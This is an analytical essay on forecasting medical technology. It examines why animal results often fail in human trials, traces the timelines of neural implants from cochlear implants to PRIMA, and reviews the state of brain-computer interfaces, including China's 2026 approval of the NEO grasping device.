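Even a large, randomised, blinded experiment can mislead if the animals differ from the patients. *Beyond Recanalization*, a review of stroke treatment, reports that many drug candidates came from tests on young, healthy, male rodents. Stroke patients are typically older, and many have high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease.

Animals can also be treated sooner than patients. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped and patients after about 19.4 minutes, according to one of the reviews in Ineichen and colleagues. A drug that works only within the first ten minutes could therefore succeed in animals and fail in patients.

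The animals' injuries can also be in a different place from patients' injuries. Entwistle and colleagues note that more than 80% of animal studies of spinal cord injury bruise the cord at chest level, though about half of patients have neck injuries. A forecaster can usually spot this sort of mismatch, because the first paper gives the animals' age and sex, the location of the injury and the delay before treatment. The forecaster needs another source to compare these details with hospital practice.

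### Differences between species

Older rats and longer delays would not remove every mismatch, because some of the biology differs. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* proposes one such difference for stroke. In most animal studies, researchers block an artery for a while, restore the blood flow and then give the drug. They measure success by the amount of dead tissue at the end, so the drug can succeed only by limiting further damage after blood flow returns. If the damage grows much less at that stage in people whose doctors have removed the clot, the drug has little left to prevent.

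Species differences can hide harm as well as benefit. Ineichen and colleagues point out that natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because it comes from a virus that rodents don't carry. More careful mouse studies would have missed it too. A first paper rarely helps a forecaster anticipate such problems, so the forecaster has to judge by how well scientists understand the human disease.

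### Where the effect disappeared in stroke

Stroke research helps separate some of these causes because researchers have tested many of the same treatments in animals, small human trials and large ones. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues (2020), whose work Ineichen and colleagues summarise, compared 37 treatments across 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. The benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again from early trials to phase 3. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues attributed this to missing randomisation and blinding in the animal studies, different measures of success, and samples that were too small in both the animal studies and the early trials.

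Differences between rodents and humans cannot explain the second drop, because both groups of trials were in people. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found the same pattern. More than a third of the early trials reported a benefit, but no phase 3 trial convincingly did. Most of the early trials had randomised their patients and blinded the assessors. Their main difference from the phase 3 trials was their smaller size, which suggests that luck and selection again contributed to the drop. A good result in a few dozen patients therefore needs its own discount.

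Some of the stroke failures are weak evidence about animal research, because the treatments entered human testing before the animal results were out. Researchers tried 114 of 1,026 candidate treatments in patients, and *The 1027th target candidate in stroke* reports that this was true of 42% of the 114.

*Found in translation* (2014) defends the animal work, arguing that laboratory research has improved stroke care, sometimes without the usual chain of trials, and that some animal experiments correctly predicted what later happened in people. It also counts cases in which animals reproduced something doctors already knew. Those are weaker evidence for a forecaster, since a researcher who knows the human result can adjust the model until it agrees. The successful predictions show that the animal work has value, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the failures.

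### Progesterone for brain injury

Progesterone had far more support than a single first demonstration. *A Clinical Trial of Progesterone for Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Skolnick, Maas and colleagues, 2014) counts more than 180 experiments, by 20 research groups using four species and 22 injury models, that found it protected the nervous system.

Two small trials in patients were also positive. *Therapeutic effects of progesterone and its metabolites in traumatic brain injury* describes an American trial of 100 people in which progesterone halved the death rate, and a Chinese trial of 159 in which treated patients died less often and recovered better. Only 23 people in the American trial received a placebo, so each death in that group moved its death rate by more than four percentage points.

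Both large trials that followed failed. In Skolnick's trial, which ran in 21 countries, 50.4% of patients on progesterone had a good outcome, against 50.5% on placebo. The other, ProTECT III, stopped early because it had no realistic chance of showing a benefit. Emory University's *Progesterone offers no significant benefit in traumatic brain injury clinical trial* (2014) gives the share with a good outcome as 51% on progesterone and 56% on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

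So many groups have found a benefit that luck in any one laboratory is a poor explanation, although selective publication may have hidden some failures. *Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a 2024 experiment in which mice given progesterone an hour after injury had less swelling and better spatial memory than untreated mice. The effect in rodents may well be real but not apply to patients treated up to four or eight hours after a car crash.

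Researchers have proposed several reasons. David Wright, who led ProTECT III, pointed to differences in patients' injuries, delays and underlying health. *Brain-derived neurotrophic factor and related mechanisms that mediate and influence progesterone-induced neuroprotection* contrasts this variety with the uniform injuries in animals, and suggests that the dose was wrong or that only some patients benefit. Skolnick's team confirmed that progesterone reached the same level in the blood as in an earlier positive trial, but did not measure it in the fluid around the brain. Walter Koroshetz, then acting head of the US institute that funded ProTECT III, concluded that researchers should check that a drug has the intended biological effect in people before starting a large trial. Without that check, they cannot tell whether a trial failed because of the drug or the dose.

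### Is a lot of animal evidence a bad sign?

Four injury treatments, including progesterone, had the animal studies that most often led to trials, but all four had disappointing results in people. Entwistle and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that so many positive publications "may have been a warning sign".

Four cases are too few to support that. Even by the looser definition, only 8.4% of the drugs in the same review won approval for the tested injury. If each of the four treatments had that chance, all four would fail about 70% of the time. Even if each had a 30% chance, all four would fail about one time in four. The four failures are therefore consistent with heavily studied treatments doing worse than average, the same or much better.

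The ranking is also unreliable. It orders treatments by the share of their animal studies that "progressed" to a human trial, which was six of 12 for progesterone. But trials test treatments rather than individual studies, and the database includes only those 12 progesterone studies, while Skolnick's team counted at least 180. All four treatments were already available in hospitals, so doctors could start trials without waiting for a company to develop them. Cooling, another of the four, is not a clear failure either, because Entwistle's entry for it includes oxygen loss at birth, and hospitals in rich countries now routinely cool babies with that injury.

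The progesterone case supports the narrower conclusion that repeating a study in similar animals with similar injuries cannot show that the animal model resembles patients. Repeats make it less likely that the original result was luck, but after the first few, each one should change a forecast very little.

### What changes when the technology is a device

Overstated effects are a smaller problem for some claims about implants. Whether an electrode picks up signals from brain cells is a yes-or-no question, and a researcher can watch thousands of signals arrive in a single session, so a positive result is unlikely to be luck. Electrical signalling in the brain is also similar enough across mammals that an electrode that records in a mouse will probably record something in a person.

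A laboratory can still introduce selection bias by presenting its best animal, best session or longest-lasting electrode. A claim that an implant improves memory or mood rests on comparing noisy scores, as a drug trial does, so it needs the same discount and precautions. A clean recording from an electrode is little evidence that a plan requiring better memory will work. Medical nanoparticles are more like drugs, because they depend on the body to carry them to the right place.

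Implanted devices face additional problems. A mouse brain weighs about half a gram and a human brain about 1,300 grams, so a probe a few millimetres long that spans much of a mouse's brain reaches only a tiny part of a person's. Covering more of it requires more electrodes, wiring and surgery. Scar tissue can form around the electrodes and weaken the signal. A laboratory can accept losing a mouse to infection, but an infection could leave a patient worse off than before the operation.

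Wear is the hardest of these to detect in a first paper, because a mouse lives for only about two years. Suppose an implant has five parts that must all work, and each has a 3% chance of failing in any year. After six months, 93% of the implants still work, and a study of ten animals has a 47% chance of finding no failures. After ten years, only 22% still work. A six-month study could therefore be well designed and honestly reported but still miss a fault that would make the product fail.

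Manufacturing comes later still. Engineers can hand-pick a prototype's parts and repair it between sessions, but a company has to make thousands of devices that behave alike and stay sealed inside the body for years. Compared with a drug, a first demonstration of an implant is often better evidence that the principle works, but it leaves more engineering to do. A forecaster should therefore reduce the discount for the chance that the result is false, but keep most of the discount for delay.

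### Reasons for a smaller discount

Some first demonstrations deserve more confidence than others, but researchers have had limited success identifying which. None of the early-trial features examined in the stroke analysis above reliably predicted the phase 3 result. The cancer project tested five possible predictors of a successful repeat, including whether the original authors shared their materials, and none was consistently linked to success. The adjustments below therefore rest more on reasoning about the causes of failure than on measured success rates, so they should probably be modest.

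The most direct way to guard against luck and local bias is to have an independent laboratory repeat the experiment, especially when the laboratories fix their methods in advance. Beretta (2025) reports a trial of this kind, run at several centres, of remote ischaemic conditioning in rodents with stroke. The technique briefly restricts blood flow elsewhere in the body to try to protect the brain. Two days later, 55% of treated animals had a good outcome, against 36% of the others, but the reduction in dead tissue was small. A modest effect found across several centres is usually a better basis for a forecast than a spectacular one from a single laboratory, and it is better still if the repeats use older animals or delay treatment by a time that hospitals could match.

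Results in large animals matter most for implants. Sheep, pigs and monkeys have bigger brains than mice and live longer, so researchers can use them to test the surgery, the length of the probes and several years of wear. When researchers test a drug, a larger animal may still have a different disease from the patients' or an injury that is unrealistically uniform.

Prior human use of the components also helps devices more than drugs. People had taken progesterone, minocycline and erythropoietin for other purposes long before the injury trials, which made the trials easier to start but did not make the drugs work. If surgeons have implanted the same electrode material, casing and battery in people for years, that use has already tested for some of the main reasons an implant might fail. A new implant made mostly of such parts therefore deserves a noticeably smaller discount than one that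 needs a new material, a new operation and a new factory.

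## How long did earlier neural implants take to reach patients?

Several older implants that electrically stimulate the nervous system have been around long enough for a forecaster to trace them from the first patient to routine use or abandonment. The cochlear implant and deep brain stimulation became established treatments. Studying only those two would introduce survivorship bias, so the comparison also needs implants that failed in large trials or won approval and then left the market.

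### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the cochlea, part of the inner ear. André Djourno and Charles Eyriès first stimulated the nerve directly in Paris in 1957, according to *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom*. *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research* dates the first implant to 1961, when William House and John Doyle operated in Los Angeles.

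House's devices had a single channel, so they sent the same signal to the whole nerve. An implant with several channels can send different signals to different places along the cochlea, which respond to different pitches. Graeme Clark began working towards one in Australia in 1967, and his team implanted its first prototype in 1978. *From Silence to Sound* recounts that colleagues told him the idea was futile and that operating on the inner ear would be reckless. In 1978 the German physiologist Rainer Klinke also asserted that "from a physiological point of view, cochlear implants will not work". Blake Wilson, an engineer who worked on the modern implant, quotes him in an article for EMBS, a biomedical engineering society.

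The FDA approved House's device for adults in 1984 and for children in 1986 (*New Criteria of Indication and Selection of Patients to Cochlear Implant*). It approved the first multichannel implant in 1985 (*Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market*). The first approval came 27 years after the Paris experiment and 23 years after the first Los Angeles implant, but the multichannel approval came only seven years after Clark's first patient.

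Most people with an approved implant still could not follow speech by ear alone. Wilson reports that a 1988 conference of the US National Institutes of Health estimated that about one in 20 patients could converse normally without lip-reading. A second conference, in 1995, expected most people with the latest processors to score above 80% on sentences with plenty of context. Between the two conferences, engineers had found much better ways to code sound for the electrodes. If a forecaster in 1978 had been asked when cochlear implants would "work", either 1984 or about 1993 could have been a correct answer, depending on what the question meant. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022) reports that speech recognition in quiet with one implant has hardly improved since then.

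Wilson reports half a million recipients in early 2016 and projects a million in early 2020 by extending an exponential trend. That trend doubles the number of recipients every four years, and extending it backwards puts the 10,000th recipient at about 1993. The millionth came around 2022, two years later than projected.

These numbers are large, but they meet only a small part of the need. Fewer than 6% of the Americans who could benefit from a cochlear implant have one, although most insurers cover it. *Patient preferences for Remote cochlear implant management* reports that 5% to 10% of eligible adults in developed countries have one. The number of operations is still growing. In Italy, it rose from 537 in 2001 to 1,595 in 2023, according to *Trends and Incidence of Hearing Implant Utilization in Italy*.

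### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator, usually in the chest. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reported implants to the 1970s, when doctors used them to treat chronic pain. US regulators never approved that use, because two multicentre trials did not show enough benefit.

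The modern form of deep brain stimulation (DBS) dates from 1987 in Grenoble. Surgeons there treated severe tremor by destroying a tiny part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, after testing the spot with an electric current. Alim-Louis Benabid's team noticed that rapid pulses stopped the tremor without destroying tissue, so they began leaving the electrode in place. The FDA approved DBS for tremor in 1997 and for advanced Parkinson's disease in 2002. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covered it nationally from 2003.

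Approval came 24 years after the first published pain implant in 1973, but only ten years after the Grenoble work in 1987. The ten-year figure suits a technology that already does what a plan needs. If researchers have shown only that an electrode can sit safely in the brain, and still hope to find a use for it, the 24-year figure is a closer match.

More than 244,000 people have had DBS, but Jha and colleagues report that only 1% to 2% of eligible US patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor have the operation each year. This is an annual rate, although the paper later describes a plateau at "1% to 2% utilization", which could be misread as the share who ever have the operation. If 1% to 2% of the same group had surgery every year, 10% to 18% would have had it after ten years. The paper also cites a study of 665,765 Medicare patients with Parkinson's disease, of whom about 1%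 had DBS between 2007 and 2009, but that group included many people whose disease did not require surgery. Uptake is slow on all of these measures, and Black patients with Parkinson's disease were five times less likely than white patients to have the operation.

Early results of DBS for depression were almost as good as those for tremor. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported that four of six patients with treatment-resistant depression improved markedly and stayed better for six months. Two manufacturers then paid for randomised trials, each stimulating a different part of the brain. Every patient had the surgery, but in a randomly chosen group the stimulator stayed off during the blinded phase.

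In Medtronic's trial, which Dougherty and colleagues published in 2015, 20% of the treated patients responded, compared with 14% of the others. Medtronic stopped the trial after 30 patients. In St. Jude Medical's trial of 90 patients, which Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, 20% of the treated patients and 17% of the others responded. The company stopped recruiting when an interim analysis showed that success was unlikely.

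About half the patients in the larger trial had responded after two years, by which time everyone's stimulator was on. Supporters conclude that six months was too short a test. They may be right, but there was no untreated group left to show how many patients would have recovered anyway. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, began a new trial in 2024, so DBS for depression is better counted as unfinished than as abandoned.

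### Freehand and Argus II

Freehand restored some grasp to people whose neck injuries had paralysed their hands. *Myoelectric signal from below the level of spinal cord injury* describes how it works. The user raises one shoulder, a sensor measures the movement, and an external unit sends a radio signal to a stimulator in the chest. The stimulator then closes the fingers in proportion to the shrug, using eight electrodes on the muscles of the forearm and hand.

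The first person received the Freehand system in 1986, and the FDA approved it in 1997. Its maker, NeuroControl, stopped selling it for commercial reasons in 2001, after about 250 people had received one. The system performed its basic function, and the participant in the case report had used one since 1996, but it suited only people with a particular level of injury and enough remaining shoulder movement to control it.

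Argus II was a retinal implant for blindness caused by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to 60 electrodes on the retina. Research on the Argus series began in 1990, and six patients received the first version in 2002, according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*. The trial that led to Argus II's approval enrolled 30 people between 2007 and 2009. *Visual Neurorestoration* reports that 96% of them became better at locating objects, but only 23% became better at telling the direction of stripes. It also reports that 30% had at least one serious adverse event.

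European regulators approved Argus II in 2011. The FDA followed in 2013 with a humanitarian device exemption, a route for devices that treat small groups of patients. The maker has to show that the device is safe and probably beneficial, which is less than the reasonable assurance of effectiveness that ordinary approval requires.

According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026), Second Sight, the manufacturer of Argus II, had hoped to reach 2,000 patients in five years, but only about 350 had received the implant after nearly a decade. The company had taken in almost $300 million in investment and grants, roughly $860,000 per recipient, and earned about $32 million. It began phasing out Argus II in 2019 and paused technical support in 2020. BBC's *Bionic eyes* reports that when one user's video processor broke that November, he lost his artificial vision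 until he found spare parts through other patients and doctors.

### PRIMA

The newest retinal implant, PRIMA, is for people who have lost their central vision to geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. A surgeon slides a chip two millimetres wide under the retina. Glasses project a camera's image onto the chip in infrared light, and each of the chip's 378 pixels converts the light into a current, which stimulates the surviving retinal cells. Its makers call PRIMA a BCI, although it does not read brain activity.

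By 2013, researchers had shown that such a chip could produce responses in the visual cortex of rats. Five patients received PRIMA in its first human study, which began around the start of 2018. *Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that all five saw patterns in areas where they had been blind.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports the pivotal trial, in which surgeons at 17 European sites implanted the device in 38 people. After a year, 26 of the 32 people who could be tested (81%) had gained at least ten letters on an eye chart. Counting the other six as failures lowers this to 68%. The average gain was 25.5 letters. Nineteen people had serious adverse events, mostly soon after surgery, and most of these resolved.

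This is a strong result for an eye disease in which no treatment had restored sight, but the trial had no control group. Participants could also magnify the image up to twelve times. Without zoom, their vision through the implant averaged about 20/417, the sharpest the pixels allow, so some of the gain comes from magnification, though other low-vision aids typically add only about 12 letters. A questionnaire on how impaired vision affected participants' lives showed no clear change, but Holz and colleagues suggest that it may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little.

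Science Corp. (2026), which now owns PRIMA, reports that the average gain had grown to 29 letters after three years. But the company could assess vision in only 18 of the 38 people at that point, and those who stayed may have been the ones who did best.

PRIMA received European approval in July 2026. According to Stan's *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (2026), as of November the company was seeking a humanitarian device exemption in the United States, the route Argus II took. The Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026) that the company plans dozens of implants in 2026 and about 200 in 2027. At 200 a year, PRIMA would take fifty years to reach 10,000 users, so it will come into routine use within a planner's horizon only if sales grow very quickly.

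### The intervals

| Implant | First animal result | First human use | US approval | Years between | 10,000th user or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | No clear date | 1957 (stimulation), 1961 (implant) | 1984 | 27 or 23 | 10,000th user about 1993 |
| DBS for movement disorders | No clear date | 1973 (for pain), 1987 (for tremor) | 1997 | 24 or 10 | More than 244,000 users; date of the 10,000th unknown |
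| DBS for depression | No clear date | 2003 | None | 23 so far | Two pivotal trials stopped |
| Freehand | No clear date | 1986 | 1997 | 11 | Withdrawn 2001, about 250 users |
| Argus II | Research began 1990 | 2002 (first version) | 2013 (Europe 2011) | 11 | Withdrawn 2019, about 350 users |
| PRIMA | 2013 | About 2018 | Pending (Europe 2026) | 8 so far | Neither yet |

The second column is mostly empty because these technologies did not follow the route from mouse to patient that drugs usually take. Surgeons discovered the effect of DBS on tremor in the operating theatre. The idea of treating depression with it came largely from scans of patients' brains. PRIMA is the only case here with a clear date for the stage equivalent to an implant that works in mice, and it took 13 years to get from rats to its first approval. The median was ten years for the successful treatments that Ineichen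 and colleagues followed from their first animal study.

Counting from the 1961 cochlear implant and the 1987 tremor patients, the median time from first human use to US approval for the whole group is 11 years. Counting from 1957 and 1973 instead raises it to 24. Both are Kaplan-Meier estimates that treat PRIMA and DBS for depression as unfinished. Drugs took about 7.5 years on average from first clinical testing to US approval, so implants look slower from either starting point, but the gap is about 3.5 or 16.5 years depending on which early patients a forecaster counts from.

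Much of the gap comes from prototypes. A drug that enters human trials is usually the same chemical that the regulator later approves, whereas the first implant in a person tends to be a crude prototype of the eventual product. Argus II itself took only six years from its first trial patient in 2007 to US approval, and the multichannel cochlear implant took seven, both close to the average for drugs. When a laboratory announces a first human implant, it therefore matters a great deal whether the company intends to sell that version or still has to redesign it.

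### What took the time

Engineers had to build hardware that could survive in the body for years without harming it. House worked on this from the mid-1960s with Jack Urban, who ran an aerospace research company. DBS was easier to start because its developers could adapt the stimulator and battery from cardiac pacemakers and the targeting methods from older brain operations. PRIMA gets its power from the projected light, so it needs no cable through the wall of the eye, which simplifies the surgery. Argus II used custom components that were expensive for contract manufacturers to make, and low sales kept the unit price high.

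Cochlear implants were then delayed for years because nobody knew which signals the brain could use, a problem that better hardware alone could not solve. Wilson argues that an implant only has to deliver enough information in the right form, and the brain then does most of the processing. Early devices did not deliver enough, and their results were as poor as the critics had predicted.

Surgery slowed the spread of these implants more than regulatory approval did. Few eye surgeons had done anything like the Argus II operation, and many clinics that tried it waited to be paid before doing another. Deep brain stimulation still requires a specialist team and long sessions to adjust the settings for each patient.

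Benefit took longest to prove for conditions in which improvement is hard to observe. A tremor stops within seconds of the current being switched on, so researchers can compare each patient with and without stimulation. Depression fluctuates, responds to hope and attention, and may take months to lift, so a treatment that looked impressive in six patients could fail in a trial that compared it with a switched-off stimulator. Testing an implant meant to improve judgement or memory would probably be more like testing one for depression than one for tremor.

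Early forecasts are more likely to leave out payment than any other stage. Medicare was covering DBS a year after its approval for Parkinson's disease. Second Sight negotiated a Medicare rate of $150,000 for the Argus II device, but surgery and rehabilitation added $350,000, and some insurers decided each case separately. PRIMA is now at this stage. Science Corp. was still applying for reimbursement country by country when it announced the European launch.

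Of the five implants in the table that were approved somewhere, two are known to have passed 10,000 users and two left the market with a few hundred each. That would be too few for a plan that needs an implant in wide use, but Freehand could in principle have been enough for a plan that needs only a few dozen users, as long as somebody kept paying for repairs.

### How well these cases fit a new implant

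These six cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they were chosen for being well remembered and so leave out any implant that a company quietly dropped after two operations. The intervals are a little more useful because they include slow and unfinished cases, but adding one more implant could change the median by years.

All six devices stimulate nerves, muscles or the brain, while many proposed implants would read intended movement or speech. The brain can learn to interpret a poor signal from a stimulating device, but a device that reads the brain has to interpret the signal itself. Software can do more of this now than it could in 1984. It is hard to say which of these differences affects the timetable more.

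The patients were also ill or disabled, and often had no good alternative. Even so, most people who could benefit from a cochlear implant do not have one. Jha and colleagues note that most Americans support brain implants that treat disease but oppose them for elective enhancement. Healthy people would probably adopt implants even more slowly, unless the benefit were much larger than any these devices have offered.

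Later implants can build on earlier ones, which is the best reason to expect shorter lags. The multichannel cochlear implant took less than a third as long as the single-channel one. Onward Medical, which makes stimulators for spinal cord injury, is deliberately trying to repeat this. It released an external device first, receiving US marketing permission at the end of 2024 after a trial with 60 patients. Its implanted version, now in a pivotal trial, resembles the spinal stimulators that surgeons have fitted for pain for decades. Powell and Zhou think this will make surgeons and insurers easier to persuade, though they warn that the operation may be too risky for many patients.

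However, the recent dates do not yet show that implants in general are reaching patients faster. PRIMA's eight years to European approval may be typical of its generation or the fastest, and we won't know which until the other implants have been approved or abandoned.

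## Where do brain-computer interfaces stand after almost thirty years of human trials?

Only one implanted BCI that reads brain activity has reached the market. China approved it in March 2026 for people whose neck injuries have paralysed their hands, and its only function is to close a glove around an object when the user intends to grasp it. Other implanted BCIs can move cursors, produce speech or steer robotic arms, but so far only for people in trials.

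### How a BCI turns an intention into an action

An implanted BCI has four parts. Electrodes pick up electrical activity in the brain, and electronics send the signal to a computer. A program called the decoder estimates what the person is trying to do, and an output device carries it out. People with paralysis can use a BCI because the motor cortex, which controls movement, often stays active when they try to move, even though its signals no longer reach their muscles.

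Decoding builds on experiments with monkeys, which Chandrasekaran, Fifer and colleagues (2021) review in *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces*. A neuron in the motor cortex tends to fire fastest when the arm moves in one preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement departs from it. A common formula for this is

firing rate = *b* + *m* cos(*θ* − *p*)

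where *b* is the neuron's average rate, *m* is how strongly direction affects it, *θ* is the direction of movement and *p* is the preferred direction.

In an invented example, two neurons each fire 20 spikes per second on average, and up to 10 more or fewer depending on the direction in which the person intends to move. Neuron A fires fastest for movement to the right and neuron B for movement upwards. If A fires at 25 spikes per second, the cosine of the angle between the intended direction and rightward is 0.5, so the person is aiming 60° above or below rightward. If B fires at 28.7 spikes per second at the same moment, the person is aiming 60° above.

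Neurons fire irregularly, so a decoder needs many of them to distinguish similar movements. It needs far less information to detect whether someone is trying to grasp.

Each person's signals are different, so the decoder has to learn them. The user repeatedly attempts or imagines a movement on cue while the program records the accompanying brain activity. Researchers have tried decoders ranging from simple linear formulas to deep neural networks.

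### Inside the brain, on its surface or in a vein

Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can record individual neurons. The most widely used is the Utah array, a piece of silicon four millimetres square with 96 spikes, which a surgeon pushes into the cortex with an air-powered tool. In BrainGate, the longest-running BCI trial, gold wires connect the array to a socket that sticks out through the scalp. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, instead uses flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game* reports that up to 85% of the threads pulled back within weeks in the company's first patient, though he had already used the implant to control a cursor and play chess.

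Electrodes on the surface of the brain usually record the combined activity of thousands of neurons. A surgeon can place them under or on top of the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. They do not pierce brain tissue, but Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) warn in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that this changes the long-term risks without necessarily lowering them.

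The American company Synchron makes an implant that doesn't require opening the skull. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes this device, the Stentrode, which is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Doctors guide it through the blood vessels to a large vein at the top of the brain, and a lead connects it to a transmitter under the collarbone. The electrodes are further from the neurons than a Utah array's, and the patient needs drugs to prevent clots. In the first trial, participants took two such drugs for three months and then aspirin for the rest of the year.

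### From a single switch to 78 words a minute

In one of the first human demonstrations, in the late 1990s, Kennedy and Bakay gave a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) an implant with a single recording site. She learned to control her brain signal in an on-or-off way, which let her use it as a switch.

Later participants had arrays of many electrodes and could move a cursor, then a robotic arm. In 2016 Bouton and colleagues used decoded signals to stimulate a paralysed man's forearm muscles, and he could open his hand, grasp a bottle and stir its contents. *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians, describes another man who could feed himself with the help of two arrays in the cortex, 36 stimulating electrodes for his arm and a motorised support. A third man climbed stairs on crutches, with electrodes over his motor cortex controlling a stimulator on his spinal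 cord.

Communication has improved even more. Before 2020, users usually typed by moving a cursor around an on-screen keyboard or by clicking to select letters. Newer systems decode attempted speech from the brain areas that control the face and mouth. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies up to December 2024. The fastest result in the review was 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. For comparison, it gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation.

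That speed gives a rough upper limit on how much information the decoder delivered. Choosing one word from 1,024 equally likely words conveys log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so 78 words a minute is at most

78 × 10 / 60 = 13 bits per second.

The true figure is lower because some words are much more likely than others and the decoder makes mistakes. Conversation at 160 words a minute with the same vocabulary would have a limit of about 27 bits per second. This BCI greatly helps a person who cannot speak, but a healthy person using it would communicate at about half the speed of talking.

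Accuracy is harder to compare between studies, because it depends on the number of options. Picking the right word from a thousand 80% of the time is much harder than distinguishing grasping from resting with the same accuracy. In one study in the clinicians' review, a man hit 87% of targets with a cursor that moved in two dimensions and 80% when it moved in three.

Recent work has expanded what one implant can do. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025) describes a man with a spinal cord injury who flew a quadcopter in a computer game by attempting to move his fingers. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026), Brosler, Liu and colleagues used a single surface array to decode a phrase and a gesture at the same time and show both on an avatar.

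Two of the study's three participants attempted phrases and gestures together. One of them had ten of each, which makes 100 possible messages, or 6.6 bits per attempt if all are equally likely. Decoders trained only on separate speech and gestures did worse when the participants attempted both together, because the two activities use some of the same brain areas. Training on combined attempts as well improved the results. A decoder that works well on a laboratory task may therefore need retraining before it works in ordinary life, where people talk and move at the same time.

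### How many people have had one, and how safely

Xing and colleagues cite a count of 28 long-term BCI trials from 1998 to 2023, run by 21 research groups, with 67 implanted people and 165 published papers. That is fewer than three new participants a year and about two and a half papers per participant. Another review with broader inclusion criteria counted 214 patients. Dohle and colleagues counted only implants for people with movement or speech impairments and identified 80 users, 57 from published studies and 23 from sources such as press releases and emails with investigators.

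The pace of implantation has risen sharply since 2023. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants since January 2024, and the main trial of the Chinese device enrolled 32. Together they have implanted almost as many people in about three years as were counted in the 25 years from 1998 to 2023.

| System | Position of electrodes | Number of electrodes | People and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | In the cortex | 96 per array, one or two arrays | 14 people, 872 days on average |
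| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 people, the first in January 2024 |
| NEO (China) | Outside the dura | 8 | 32 people in the main trial, results at up to six months |
| Stentrode | In a vein | 16 | Four people in the first trial, one year |

BrainGate has the most detailed safety record. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers everyone who received BrainGate's arrays from 2004 to 2021, a total of 12,203 days with an implant. Participants had 342 adverse events, of which 68 were related to the device, including six serious ones. About half of the 68 were skin irritation or other changes around the incision or the socket. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and the device caused no deaths or permanent disability. Six participants died of the diseases that had paralysed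 them.

This is encouraging for people with severe paralysis, but finding no lasting harm in 14 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. Two participants with previous brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery. When surgeons removed one array, a piece of tissue about five millimetres across came away with it, including some of the cortex. The participant returned to her usual activities the next day, but a healthy volunteer might reasonably refuse that risk.

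Other designs have been tested for less time or in fewer people. After a year, none of the four people in Synchron's first trial had a blocked vein, and the device had moved by less than half a millimetre on average. A woman in Utrecht used an implant with electrodes on the brain's surface at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way of starting a conversation. She stopped using it 7.5 years after the operation because her control had become unreliable, although engineers found no technical fault. A planner who needs an implant to work for a decade has very few cases to judge from.

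There is even less evidence on whether BCIs improve people's lives. Of the 112 studies that Dohle and colleagues reviewed, only 20 (17.9%) measured a clinical outcome, such as a score on a standard test of hand function. Most measured how well the decoder worked or whether the user could complete a laboratory task, and 71 of them had a single participant. The FDA has pointed out that the field lacks a suitable measure of benefit. Many BCIs have reached first human use, but they have rarely produced the sort of evidence expected from a pivotal trial.

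### What China approved

The approved device is NEO, short for Neural Electronic Opportunity, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. Its eight electrodes lie on top of the dura. A small implant in the skull receives power and sends data wirelessly, so it needs no battery and no wire through the skin. The decoder detects when the user intends to grasp or relax, and an air-powered glove moves the fingers.

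China's National Medical Products Administration registered NEO on 13 March 2026. Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026) calls this the first approval of a BCI for commercial use. According to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026), the device is for patients aged 18 to 60 who have quadriplegia from a neck injury and cannot grasp objects. Neuracle may now sell it in China for these patients. The approval does not cover typing, speech, walking or use by healthy people.

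The main evidence comes from a trial led by Huashan Hospital in Shanghai. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 patients, while China Daily counts 36 participants in clinical trials, probably because it includes four people from earlier studies. Huxiu's *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026) takes the trial's results from Neuracle's prospectus. The team tested patients with the Action Research Arm Test, which scores how well people handle objects of different sizes, weights and shapes. After three months, all 32 grasped meaningfully better with the BCI and glove than they had before. The team recorded no device-related adverse events.

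A perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the participants could not grasp on their own and the glove closes their fingers for them. The trial mainly shows that the decoder can trigger the glove at the right time, which is still useful to somebody who wants to pick up a cup.

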